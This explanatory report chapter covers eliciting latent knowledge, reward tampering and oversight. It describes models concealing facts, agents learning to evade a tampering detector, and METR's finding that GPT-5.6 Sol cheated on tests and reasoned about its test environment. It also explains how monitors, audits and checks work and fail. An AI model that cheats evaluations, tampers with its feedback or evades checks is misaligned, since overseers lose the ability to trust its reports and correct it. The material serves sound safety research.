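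The probe may also have learned something other than truth. If every true statement in the training set is widely believed and every false one is widely rejected, a probe for popular opinion scores as well as a probe for truth. The two would differ on common misconceptions, all of which the probe for popular opinion would wrongly label true.

### The guarded vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines this ambiguity with a thought experiment. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and machinery. Its *predictor* predicts what the cameras will show, given the current video and a proposed series of actions. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to a human judge.

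Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predicted video would look perfect, but the predictor probably had to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations to predict the video accurately. Christiano and colleagues suggest informal criteria by which a network plausibly knows a fact if some feature of its computation reliably tracks the fact and the network performs better because of it. An accurate probe is evidence that a feature tracks the fact, but not that the tracking improves the network's performance.

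To extract the knowledge, developers could attach a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's activations and answers questions about the vault. They would train it on scenes simple enough for people to label with confidence. Two very different reporters could do well:

- A **direct translator** works out what the predictor's internal state implies about the diamond and expresses it in human terms.
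- A **human simulator** takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would conclude.

This table shows how each would answer the question "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | Label from a person watching the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | No |
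| A thief takes it after tampering with the camera | No | Yes | Yes |

If the training data contain only scenes like the first two, both reporters match every label. D'Amour and colleagues would call this training procedure underspecified. Adding scenes like the third would make things worse, because their labels would be wrong and training would favour the human simulator, which reproduces the error. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* points out that many other reporters could also fit the training data without being direct translators.

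### Proposals and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues reject a proposal as soon as they find a plausible case in which it fails. They considered these, among others:

| Proposal | Why it might favour the direct translator | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Have a person secretly tamper with the vault and label the result | The operator knows about tricks that observers miss | The reporter simulates a more thorough person, who checks for every trick a human could invent |
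| Give the people who label scenes AI assistants | They could label harder scenes correctly | Teaching people all that the predictor learned might take far more computation than training it did |
| Penalise complicated reporters | A human simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning | That model has a fixed size, while translation can become more complicated as the predictor grows |
| Penalise slow reporters | A direct translator can reuse the predictor's work | Human reasoning about the training scenes may be cheap to imitate |
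| Penalise inconsistent answers to similar scenes | A human simulator changes its answer when tampering stops being visible | The reporter may learn to give false answers that are consistent |

The Alignment Research Center, which published the problem, then offered prizes for new proposals. Its *ELK prize results* sorts most of the 197 entries into families and gives a counterexample to each. One winning idea uses the example of a thief who puts up a screen showing a false picture of the vault. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt and half as long each time after that. By the tenth attempt it takes about two milliseconds, and the camera misses the movement. A human simulator would report the theft nine times and then report that the diamond was safe, although almost nothing about the theft had changed. Developers could therefore penalise reporters whose answers jump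 when the predictor's activations barely change.

But a predictor might store its description of the vault in something like sentences. Inserting the equivalent of "not" would then change the activations only slightly but reverse their meaning, so an honest reporter would have to give very different answers.

Such counterexamples show that a method can fail but don't show how often it would fail in real networks. Christiano and colleagues accepted that limitation because they wanted methods that still work when AI systems understand far more than the people training them. They considered the penalty on slow reporters more promising than their earlier ideas, and Christiano put the chance of a solution that works in the worst case at perhaps 50%. Some people they spoke to expected training on easy questions to be enough, and experiments can at least test that expectation on existing networks.

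### Looking for truth without labels

If human labels are the problem, one remedy is to do without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, relied on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), writes each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". It subtracts the average activations of each version, so that the probe does not merely detect the last word. It then trains a probe to give probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that the two versions are true, by minimising

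L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is 0 when the probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes the probe for outputting 0.5 every time. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05, two outputs of 0.5 give 0.25, and a confident, consistent pair of 1 and 0 gives 0.

On ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average across five language models, while the models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time. A probe trained with correct labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions before the real ones. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. In that model, at least, the activations still distinguished right from wrong when the output had become less accurate.

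However, a probe can minimise this loss without tracking truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that it can do so by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could answer p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when a question has more than ten words, and the reverse when it does not. Every pair is then confident and consistent, so the loss is 0, although the probe's output has nothing to do with which answer is correct.

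The proof does not show that training would find such a probe, so Farquhar and colleagues tested whether it does on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They asked whether film reviews were positive or negative and added the word "Banana" to half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The accuracy of CCS and two other unsupervised methods on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than chance. The other two methods identified the added word accurately, as did many runs of CCS, some with 100% accuracy. The CCS runs differed only in their random starting values.

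In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert and gave her opinion of each review. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. The activations still contained information about the review, but Alice's opinion was more prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) likewise notes that once CCS has removed the difference between "Yes" and "No", the next most prominent feature may not be knowledge.

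The result also makes the human simulator more plausible. A linear probe is far too simple to simulate a person, but a language model trained on human writing may already represent what a person would think, and the probe then only has to find that representation. Farquhar and colleagues expect future unsupervised methods to have the same difficulty separating a model's knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.

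### Networks trained to answer wrongly

Labels on easy questions may be enough if the probe still works on harder ones and when the model's output is wrong. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues tested both conditions in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023). They trained eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 altered models. Each answered correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and made systematic errors when the name was "Bob". In the addition task, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it rejects 24 + 31 = 55 and accepts 24 + 31 = 65.

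The researchers trained probes only on Alice's questions and tested them on Bob's. They scored each probe by how much of the gap it closed between truthful and untruthful performance:

gap recovered = (AUC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the AUC of a probe trained to give Alice's answers in her prompts, and the floor is the AUC of a probe trained to give Bob's answers in his. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. When Mallen and colleagues trained it only on Alice's easiest questions and tested it on Bob's hardest, it recovered 75%. With an average floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, that corresponds to an AUC of about 0.79. On the arithmetic tasks, the results ranged from 49% of the gap for subtraction to 88% for multiplication.

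The correct answer was clearest in the middle layers, and probes on later layers transferred less predictably. CCS recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on a mixture of Alice's and Bob's. This drop fits Farquhar and colleagues' warning about prominent features, because the mixture adds a difference between the two characters.

These results are encouraging for the simple strategy of training on easy questions. But each model still had to answer correctly for Alice, so it had a use for the correct answer even when it gave Bob's. The researchers had also changed the models as little as possible. The probe could not have found the right answer in a network that had never learned it. The experiment provides little evidence about predictors that understand far more than people do, because the researchers needed questions whose answers they knew.

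### Detecting an unusual route to an answer

It may sometimes be enough to detect that a model produced its answer in an unusual way, without extracting the correct answer. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applies this idea to the vault. In trusted examples, the predicted video shows a diamond because light reflects from an object that stays in place. If a thief substitutes a fake, the video may look identical, but that explanation for the unchanging picture no longer holds. A detector could raise an alarm whenever the usual explanation fails.

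This differs from checking whether an input looks unusual, because a network may process a strange input normally and an ordinary-looking one abnormally. The difficulty is defining an explanation precisely enough for software to test it. The Alignment Research Center had no adequate definition and thought there was a good chance that finding explanations for large networks would be impossible.

Mallen and colleagues tried a statistical substitute. They put a probe on every layer and recorded how the probes' scores vary together on Alice's easy questions. They then used the *Mahalanobis distance*, which accounts for correlations, to measure how far each new set of scores was from that pattern. Suppose the scores from a middle and a late layer normally have a correlation of 0.95. If one score is 1.5 standard deviations above its average and the other is 1.5 below, neither is unusual alone.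 But the distance is about 9.5, compared with about 1.5 if both scores are 1.5 above.

The detector separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of 0.95, although it was given no examples of Bob's behaviour. This meas ​ures how well it recognises Bob's prompts, not how well it finds errors, because Bob's rule sometimes gives the correct answer. Every unusual case also contained an unfamiliar name, a cue that may be absent in a real failure.

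### Words a network is ready to produce

More recent work tries to read activations without deciding in advance which fact to look for. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic, introduces a method called the *Jacobian lens*. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in the activations would affect the network's present and later outputs, and average the result over 1,000 prompts. If h is the current list of activations, J the averaged effect and W the matrix that normally converts the final layer into word scores, the lens calculates

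scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

Here norm rescales the activations and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring words are those the activations tend to make the network output, now or later. Averaging over many prompts separates this general tendency from what the network is about to output in one particular prompt.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed the words "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In other examples, it revealed that the model had noticed a bug in code or had recognised search results as a *prompt injection*, an attempt to smuggle instructions into its input. In a model that the researchers had trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

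Developers could use the lens to find a warning that a system has registered but not reported, without needing labelled examples. But the lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single item in the network's vocabulary, and its results in roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable. It also does not describe most of the network's internal features. The words it lists can be ambiguous. If "bug" appears, the network may have found a bug or may only be checking for one.

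Methods that use only a model's text can sometimes reveal unreported information better than methods that examine its activations. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared both kinds of method on models trained to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. In every setting, the most effective method relied on *prefilling*, in which someone writes the beginning of the model's answer and lets it continue. However, the researchers had taught the models these facts and could check the results, whereas an operator looking for a concealed failure may not know what to ask about.

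### Accurate readings of wrong beliefs

All these methods can narrow the gap between what a system believes and what it reports, but if the belief is wrong, a perfect probe will reveal the wrong belief. Suppose a thief replaces the diamond so skilfully that the predictor does not detect the change. Its activations still represent a diamond in the vault, so a direct translator answers "Yes". Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a direct translator will be wrong whenever the predictor has been fooled. *Is ELK enough?* argues that, with some reasonable predictor designs, even a direct translator would answer "Yes" regardless of where the diamond was.

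Someone still has to compare the belief with the world, but probes can make that easier by exposing intermediate beliefs, which are often quicker to check than the final prediction. For example, a hospital may have to wait a year to learn whether a model's survival predictions were right. If a probe shows that the model represents a patient's heart as enlarged, an ultrasound can test that belief the same day. Mallen and colleagues point out that a probe can be useful even if it is no more accurate than the model's output or a human expert, as long as it makes different mistakes.

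### When activations help to predict failure

A network's activations can sometimes indicate that its output is likely to be wrong. In the previous work on software agents, the best monitor measured how far an agent's activations were from those in successful runs. *SAFE* (2025) applies a similar idea to robots controlled by *vision-language-action models*, networks that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. These robots succeed in 80–90% of attempts at familiar tasks but only 30–60% of attempts at new ones.

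The researchers recorded the activations of the network's last layer while robots carried out tasks, and labelled each run as a success or a failure. They then trained a small network to predict failure from the activations. Failing runs tended to have similar activations across different tasks, so the detector could also work on tasks it had not been trained on.

On new tasks in simulation, the detector's average AUC was 0.78. The best alternative, which also compared activations with those from labelled runs, scored 0.74. Two of the four benchmarks also allowed a comparison with methods that use the probabilities the robot's network assigned to its own actions. The best of these methods had an average AUC of 0.62, compared with 0.77 for the detector. The activations therefore contained information about failure that those probabilities did not. The detector also outperformed the alternatives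 on a real robot arm, in an experiment with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each of 13 tasks.

The researchers set the alarm threshold using *conformal prediction*, a way to set limits from past results. They look at how high the failure score rises in successful runs, then choose a threshold that at most a given share of future successful runs, such as 10%, should exceed. This guarantee does not cover how many failures the detector will catch. It also depends on new runs resembling the ones used to set the threshold, and runs of a new task may not. The researchers do not know how well the detector would transfer to a different type of robot or from simulation to the real world.

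In one illustrated run, the activations looked normal until the robot dropped a pot, then moved into the range typical of failure. The camera could record the drop, so the network received evidence that something had gone wrong. If the robot's sensors had been unable to detect the drop, the activations would not have changed in response, and no probe could have detected it.

Activations are more useful when the input contains evidence of a problem that the output does not reflect. For example, a camera system may be as confident in fog as in clear weather, but its early layers may still respond differently to the two. A detector could learn that the system makes more mistakes when those layers show signs of fog, but it would need to be trained on foggy images correctly labeled with what was on the road.

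## Systems that can influence their own feedback

Most of the blind spots described so far arose by accident. On the Royal Majesty, for example, nobody intended the antenna cable to come loose or the position alarm to compare two copies of the same error. Training can create such blind spots systematically, because it favours whatever raises the measured score. If a system can raise the score without improving anything in the world, training tends to produce that behaviour, even if nobody intended it.

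### How optimisation finds a faulty measurement

Suppose a chemical plant's control software has 1,000 possible settings. It tries each one and keeps the setting with the highest score for clean and efficient running. The true scores average 50, with a standard deviation of 10. But at one setting, the airflow carries exhaust away from the sensor, and the measured score is 60 points too high. An engineer choosing at random would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking that setting. The software picks it more than 99% of the time, because it scores about 110, while the best of the other 999 typically scores about 82. If the error were only 20 points, the software would still pick the faulty setting about one time in eight.

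*Measurement tampering* means making a measurement look good without bringing about the outcome it should reflect. The plant's software does this without any concept of a sensor. The same weakness exists in *reinforcement learning*, where a system called the agent tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a high numerical reward. The training process receives only this number, so it reinforces an action equally whether the action improved the world or the measurement was wrong. One agent trained on a boat-racing game learned to circle in a small lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, losing every race.

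### The corrupted reward channel

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, treat such cases as a single mathematical problem. Each situation s has a true reward between 0 and 1, which reflects what the designers want. The agent sees only

observed reward(s) = C_s(true reward(s))

where C_s is a *corruption function* that can differ from one situation to the next. On most of the racecourse it changes nothing, but in the lagoon it turns a true reward of 0 into a high one.

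More data from the same channel does not help, because the lagoon gives the same false reading on every visit, whereas random noise would average out. The agent learns about a situation's reward only while it is in that situation, so no reading taken elsewhere can contradict the false one.

If an agent's observed rewards can be corrupted in any way at all, no learning method is safe. For every possible world there is another in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption compensates, so the agent observes the same rewards in both and cannot tell them apart. Over 100 steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 100, so a strategy that earns 90 in one earns 10 in the other. Everitt and colleagues prove that every strategy's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst possible strategy.

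The problem remains hard even if designers know that only two situations are corrupt. With 100 risky situations, an agent that maximises observed reward can lose 99% of the available reward in the worst case, because it cannot learn which situations are corrupt. The same is true of a cautious agent that treats observed reward as evidence about the true reward instead of as its goal.

The agent can do better if it can learn about a situation from somewhere else. Suppose there are two rooms, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one room corrupts the readings taken in it:

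| | Reading in room 1 | Reading in room 2 | True rewards still possible (room 1, room 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each room reports only on itself | Room 1 is worth 0 | Room 2 is worth 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Each room reports on both | Room 1 is worth 0, room 2 is worth 1 | Room 1 is worth 0, room 2 is worth 1 | (0, 1) |

In the second row, any other answer would mean that both rooms were corrupt. More generally, if at most q situations are corrupt, the agent can learn a situation's true reward by observing it from a situation known to be sound, or from more than 2q different situations. With two corrupt situations, observations from five are enough, because the three correct readings outnumber the two false ones. This method fails if a common cause corrupts more situations than the designers allowed for.

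When no outside information is available, designers can make the agent optimise less hard. Everitt and colleagues analyse an agent that chooses at random among all situations whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. With 1,000 situations, one of them corrupt, and true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best threshold is about 0.97. Around 32 situations exceed it, so the agent has roughly a 3% chance of choosing the corrupt one and loses at most about 6% of the available reward on average. However, the agent also passes over the best option when nothing is corrupt. If good situations are rare, corrupt ones may make up most of those above the threshold, so choosing at random gives little protection.

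### When tampering pays

Designers would like to know before training whether a system could gain by tampering. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study this with *causal influence diagrams*, which draw arrows from causes to effects and mark the agent's decisions and rewards. If a chain of arrows leads from a decision through some quantity to the reward, the agent may gain by controlling that quantity. For the chemical plant, the designers want this chain:

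software's action → actual emissions → sensor reading → score

But the airflow creates a second chain, from the action straight to the sensor reading. If the software can edit the formula that calculates the score, there is a third chain. The paper gives design principles that remove the incentive to tamper with the information that goes into the score or with the scoring rule. This kind of analysis can cover only the arrows that the designers drew, and they might not have known about the airflow.

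*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes one way to remove an agent's incentive to tamper with its feedback. The agent learns models of the world and the reward from observations, and evaluates its plans using only those models. Covering the real sensor would not change the learned reward model, so the agent gains nothing by doing it. However, the agent will still prefer plans that look good because one of its models is wrong.

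A score can also rise because the system changes the people it makes predictions about. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) considers software that recommends content and is scored on how well it predicts users' clicks. Suppose half the users have narrow interests, and the software predicts 90% of their clicks correctly. The other half have varied interests, and it predicts 60% of their clicks, so its overall accuracy is 75%. If its recommendations narrow the interests of half the varied users, its accuracy rises to 82.5%, although it has not become better at predicting either kind of user. This is a case of performative prediction, but it also raises the question of whether training rewards the system for causing the change.

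The paper calls an incentive *hidden* if the system does not act on it. For example, training that scores each prediction separately gives the recommender no credit for making users more predictable later. But a change in training can make the system start acting on the incentive. If the company starts running ten versions and keeps the most accurate one each month, this selection will favour versions that narrow their users' interests, even though nobody changed the scoring rule.

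### Asking about actions the agent did not take

Uesato and colleagues propose *decoupled approval*. At each step, the agent independently chooses two actions using the same rule. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other, and training uses only that rating. The rating already accounts for long-term consequences, so the agent needs to consider only the immediate rating and has no reason to plan ahead for a chance to tamper.

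For example, a maintenance system can either repair a leak, which the supervisor rates 1, or alter the rating display, which the supervisor rates 0. Altering the display adds 10 to the next rating.

| Action carried out | Rating when asked about repairing | Rating when asked about altering |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the leak | 1 | 0 |
| Alter the display | 11 | 10 |

In ordinary training, the system receives a rating for the action it carried out. Repairing earns 1 and altering the display earns 10, so the system learns to alter the display. Decoupled approval uses all four combinations of the action carried out and the action rated. If the system alters the display with probability p, the average rating is 1 + 10p for repairing and 10p for altering. The average for repairing is always one point higher because tampering raises both averages equally.

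The tampering still slows learning. If p is one half, each rating lies 5 points above or below its average. The system would need about 200 ratings of each action before the one-point difference reached twice its standard error.

The argument assumes that tampering raises every rating by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. Suppose a system persuades its supervisor that altering the display is a good idea, without affecting the rating for repairs. Only the 10 in the bottom right of the table is then inflated, and the averages are 1 for repairing and 10p for altering. Training discourages altering if the system does it less than 10% of the time and encourages it if the system does it more often. Decoupled approval may therefore still work in such cases if the harmful action is rare to begin with.

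Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. Feedback is represented by the distance between two movable blocks, so an agent can change the feedback by pushing or throwing a block.

| How the agent learned | Episodes with tampering | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
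| Approval of the action it carried out | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward that it could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so it presumably knocked into them by accident. Most of the improvement came from using approval, even without decoupling. Agents trained this way tampered when they came across a block while collecting apples, but did not seek blocks out. With a different learning algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

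The supervisor in these experiments was a neural network already trained on the true rewards, and each agent took about 100 million steps to learn. Human supervisors could not rate that many actions. They would also have to judge actions whose results they never saw, which is harder than judging what happened.

### Training against a detector

The researchers trained the tampering detector in the table on labelled examples. When they tested it on a separate agent, it missed none of the episodes with tampering. They then used it to train a new agent, penalising the agent whenever the detector's estimate of tampering rose and ending the episode if the estimate exceeded 50%. The agent eventually learned a different way to tamper, which the detector missed in 46% of episodes. Developers who saw only the alarms might conclude that the penalty had worked.

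Uesato and colleagues suggest using a detector to decide whether to release a system instead of using it in training. This avoids optimising the system directly against the detector, but the check becomes less reliable if a team can keep trying. Suppose every version the team trains will tamper with its feedback, and the detector has an independent 5% chance of missing each one. If the team retrains until a version passes, it has a 64% chance of approving a tampering system within 20 attempts.

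### A benchmark for measurement tampering

A network that predicts measurements may have latent knowledge of tampering. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) provides four datasets for testing whether a detector can use that knowledge. Each example has a text and several yes-or-no measurements. The *trusted* examples contain no tampering, and their measurements are always correct. In the *untrusted* examples, the measurements may all be positive because the desired outcome occurred (a *real positive*) or because something interfered with all of them (a *fake positive*). The detector must tell these two cases apart without being given the correct label for any untrusted example.

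| Data set | What the detector must judge | Measurements | Training examples | Did any new technique beat the simple ones? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Is the diamond still there? | Shine, hardness and printed description | 25,000 | Yes |
| Generated stories | Will an AI in a story reach its profit target? | What an auditor would find in three checks | 3,825 | Yes |
| Text properties | Does a text meet a stated condition? | Three changes that an editor makes if it does | 5,313 | Yes |
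| Function correctness | Is a program correct? | Results of 5 to 10 tests | 113,560 | No |

The diamond set uses short computer programs to represent the guarded vault described by Christiano and colleagues. Of its 20,000 untrusted examples, 40% are real positives and 10% are fake positives, in which the diamond is gone but decoys or altered functions make all three measurements look right.

One of the more successful techniques uses disagreement between measurements. If two measurements indicate that the diamond is present and the third does not, something has probably interfered. The technique involves training a probe to distinguish such examples from trusted ones, then applying it to examples whose measurements all agree. This can work if successful tampering looks similar to failed tampering inside the network. It also requires some tampering attempts to fail and leave evidence, which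 a more capable system might avoid.

The paper is inconsistent about how well the techniques worked on the diamond set. One passage says that four of them came close to a probe trained on the correct answers, and another says that none did. The techniques did worst on the function set, which most resembles a problem developers already face. The network predicted individual measurements there with an AUC of only 0.77, compared with 0.97 on the diamond set, so it may have had little knowledge to extract. Roger and colleagues could not tell whether the techniques or the data sets were at fault.

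The researchers created the fake positives themselves, and no system was learning to evade the detectors. The results may therefore be too optimistic for a system under training, as the failure of Uesato and colleagues' detector suggests. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested many anomaly detectors on models like those that Mallen and colleagues had trained to answer wrongly for Bob. Some detectors did very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues think such methods may suit low-stakes uses but probably need further advances before high-stakes use.

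### A measurement that cheating made unusable

In June 2026, the evaluator METR could not reliably measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on its tests. METR (2026) estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes in 50% of attempts. The tests include more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

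METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, sometimes obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored these attempts:

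| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. Repeating the tests would narrow the statistical uncertainty but not settle how to score the cheating. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Even the lowest estimate is too high if METR missed some of the cheating, because it would have counted those runs as successes. METR also believes the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, so the observed rate may not apply elsewhere.

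METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was visible, because this suggests OpenAI could also detect more serious problems. It credits OpenAI with not training against the model's written reasoning, because such training could pressure the model to conceal its intentions. If a future model showed far less misbehaviour, METR might be more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. Suppose evaluators catch 90% of cheating and find it in 20 of every 100 runs, which implies that the model cheated in about 22. If they find it in only 5 of every 100 runs with the next model, they can't tell from the detected rate alone whether that model cheated in about 6 runs or still cheated in 22 and escaped detection in 17.

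### Volkswagen's laboratory and road emissions

Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that recognised the official laboratory test and ran the emissions controls fully only under test conditions. This was deliberate, but training can produce similar behaviour without anyone planning it. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation of September 2015, the software used signals including steering-wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The notice covered about 482,000 cars from model years 2009 to 2015.

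More laboratory tests would not have exposed the software, because the cars behaved properly in every one. In the terms used by Everitt and colleagues, the laboratory was a situation that gave information only about itself. Researchers at West Virginia University used portable instruments to measure emissions while driving cars on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. A third diesel car, from another manufacturer, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so driving conditions alone could not explain the Volkswagens' high emissions.

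The researchers published their findings in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, and recalled cars that December for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars on the road and found little improvement. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation.

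### Four requirements for feedback that a system cannot suppress

Someone has to choose which cases to check, an instrument has to measure the outcome, the result has to reach people, and those people have to act. A system that controls any of these steps can suppress the feedback. Reliable feedback therefore has four requirements:

1. The system cannot change the measurement except by changing the outcome.
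2. The system cannot predict which cases people will check.
3. The system does not process the result on its way to people.
4. The system cannot prevent people from responding.

The laboratory tests of Volkswagen's cars largely met three of these requirements. The cars did not interfere with the laboratory's instruments, its staff read the results directly, and regulators could refuse approval. The tests failed because the cars could predict them. Meeting all four requirements prevents suppression, but the measurement can still be wrong for other reasons, such as a badly calibrated instrument.

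#### Protecting the measurement

Uesato and colleagues' ordinary agents failed this requirement because they could move the blocks that represented their reward. Protecting a measurement usually means buying separate instruments and restricting access to them. For instance, if the chemical plant's software cannot control the gas analyser, it cannot tamper with the analyser directly, but technicians then have to clean and calibrate it themselves.

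A system cannot be completely separated from its feedback, because a useful measurement has to respond to what the system does. Suppose a chimney releases 10,000 cubic metres of gas an hour, with 100 milligrams of a pollutant in each cubic metre, which amounts to one kilogram of pollutant an hour. If the software doubles the volume by adding clean air, the concentration falls to 50 milligrams per cubic metre, but the chimney still releases one kilogram an hour. Also measuring the flow would reveal this, but only if the designers thought to do it. People are even harder to isolate from a system's influence. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that learns to make its user easier to satisfy.

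#### Keeping checks unpredictable

Suppose a system cuts corners in 10% of cases unless it recognises a check. If it recognises none of the checks, a random audit of 300 cases should find about 30 violations. If it recognises 99% of them, the audit will find 0.3 on average and has a 74% chance of finding none. The best protection is to choose cases at random after the system has produced its output, as hospitals could do with stored X-rays. This takes expert time, mostly spent on cases that are fine.

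If the results of the checks also feed into training, the penalty for a detected violation must be large enough to outweigh the reward for undetected ones. Suppose cutting a corner earns one point when it goes undetected. If 5% of cases are checked, the penalty must exceed 19 points. If those checks miss half the violations, it must exceed 39.

Some checks cannot be hidden from the system because they need special equipment or a procedure that it can detect. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about its test environment, so a check that looks like a test may not show how such a model behaves in ordinary use. Some cases are too dangerous or expensive to check at all. For example, an invasive heart test would be unjustified for some patients. A system that learns from the results of checks can also learn which kinds of case nobody checks.

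#### Delivering the result unaltered

The officers on the Royal Majesty plotted the ship's position every hour, but the coordinates came from the receiver they should have been checking. To avoid this mistake, people need to get raw data directly from the instruments, with storage for it and time to read it. A plant with 1,000 sensors that each take one reading a second produces 86 million readings a day. No one can read them all, so software has to select or summarise them. A different AI model could do this, but it might make the same mistakes as the model being checked. A compromise that takes less work is to send people a small random sample of raw readings to compare with the summaries. This can reveal routine distortion but will usually miss a single altered reading.

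The organisation responsible for a system can also restrict what the public learns from an evaluation. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post. METR reports that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions. However, OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

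#### Preserving the ability to respond

If a system cannot reach its shutdown switch, it cannot directly block a shutdown. But people also need a safe alternative to the system, and they have to accept some unnecessary shutdowns from false alarms. A hospital can stop using a model between patients, while a vehicle at speed needs another way to stop safely.

Dependence on a system can prevent people from responding to a failure even if the system does nothing to interfere. In the earlier chest X-ray example, the software cleared 4,510 of 10,000 images. If the hospital employs only enough radiologists to read the other 5,490, switching off the software would increase their workload by 82%. Managers might keep using it while they investigate a warning, and patients would remain at risk. The hospital could keep enough radiologists to take over immediately, but it would lose most of the savings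 that led it to adopt the software.

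## Why people and organisations overlook the failure

Many automated systems have a person who is supposed to watch them and step in when something goes wrong. Controlled experiments show that people in this role often miss visible errors, especially when the system usually works. Their organisation may miss the errors too, because nobody is assigned to look for them or because finding a fault would be expensive.

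### How reliable automation draws attention away

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of mistake that come from relying too much on automation. In an *omission error*, a person does nothing because the system gave no warning. In a *commission error*, she follows the system's advice although other available evidence contradicts it. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on both errors and attributes them largely to how people divide their attention. Someone with several tasks checks an automated one less often once it has worked well for a while. Since failures are rare, skipping a check almost never has a visible consequence, so she learns to check even less.

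Checking a reliable system less often is sensible up to a point. If a system fails once in 1,000 cases and each check takes 30 seconds, a supervisor spends on average more than eight hours checking for every failure she finds. But a safety plan that relies on her to catch that failure works only if she spends those hours.

In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, participants steered and managed fuel in a simulated aircraft while automation monitored the engine gauges. They noticed about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it kept switching between high and low. Participants who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all the failures. Parasuraman and Manzey found that both experts and beginners miss automation failures, that practice and instructions do not reliably prevent this, and that working in a team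 does not solve the problem.

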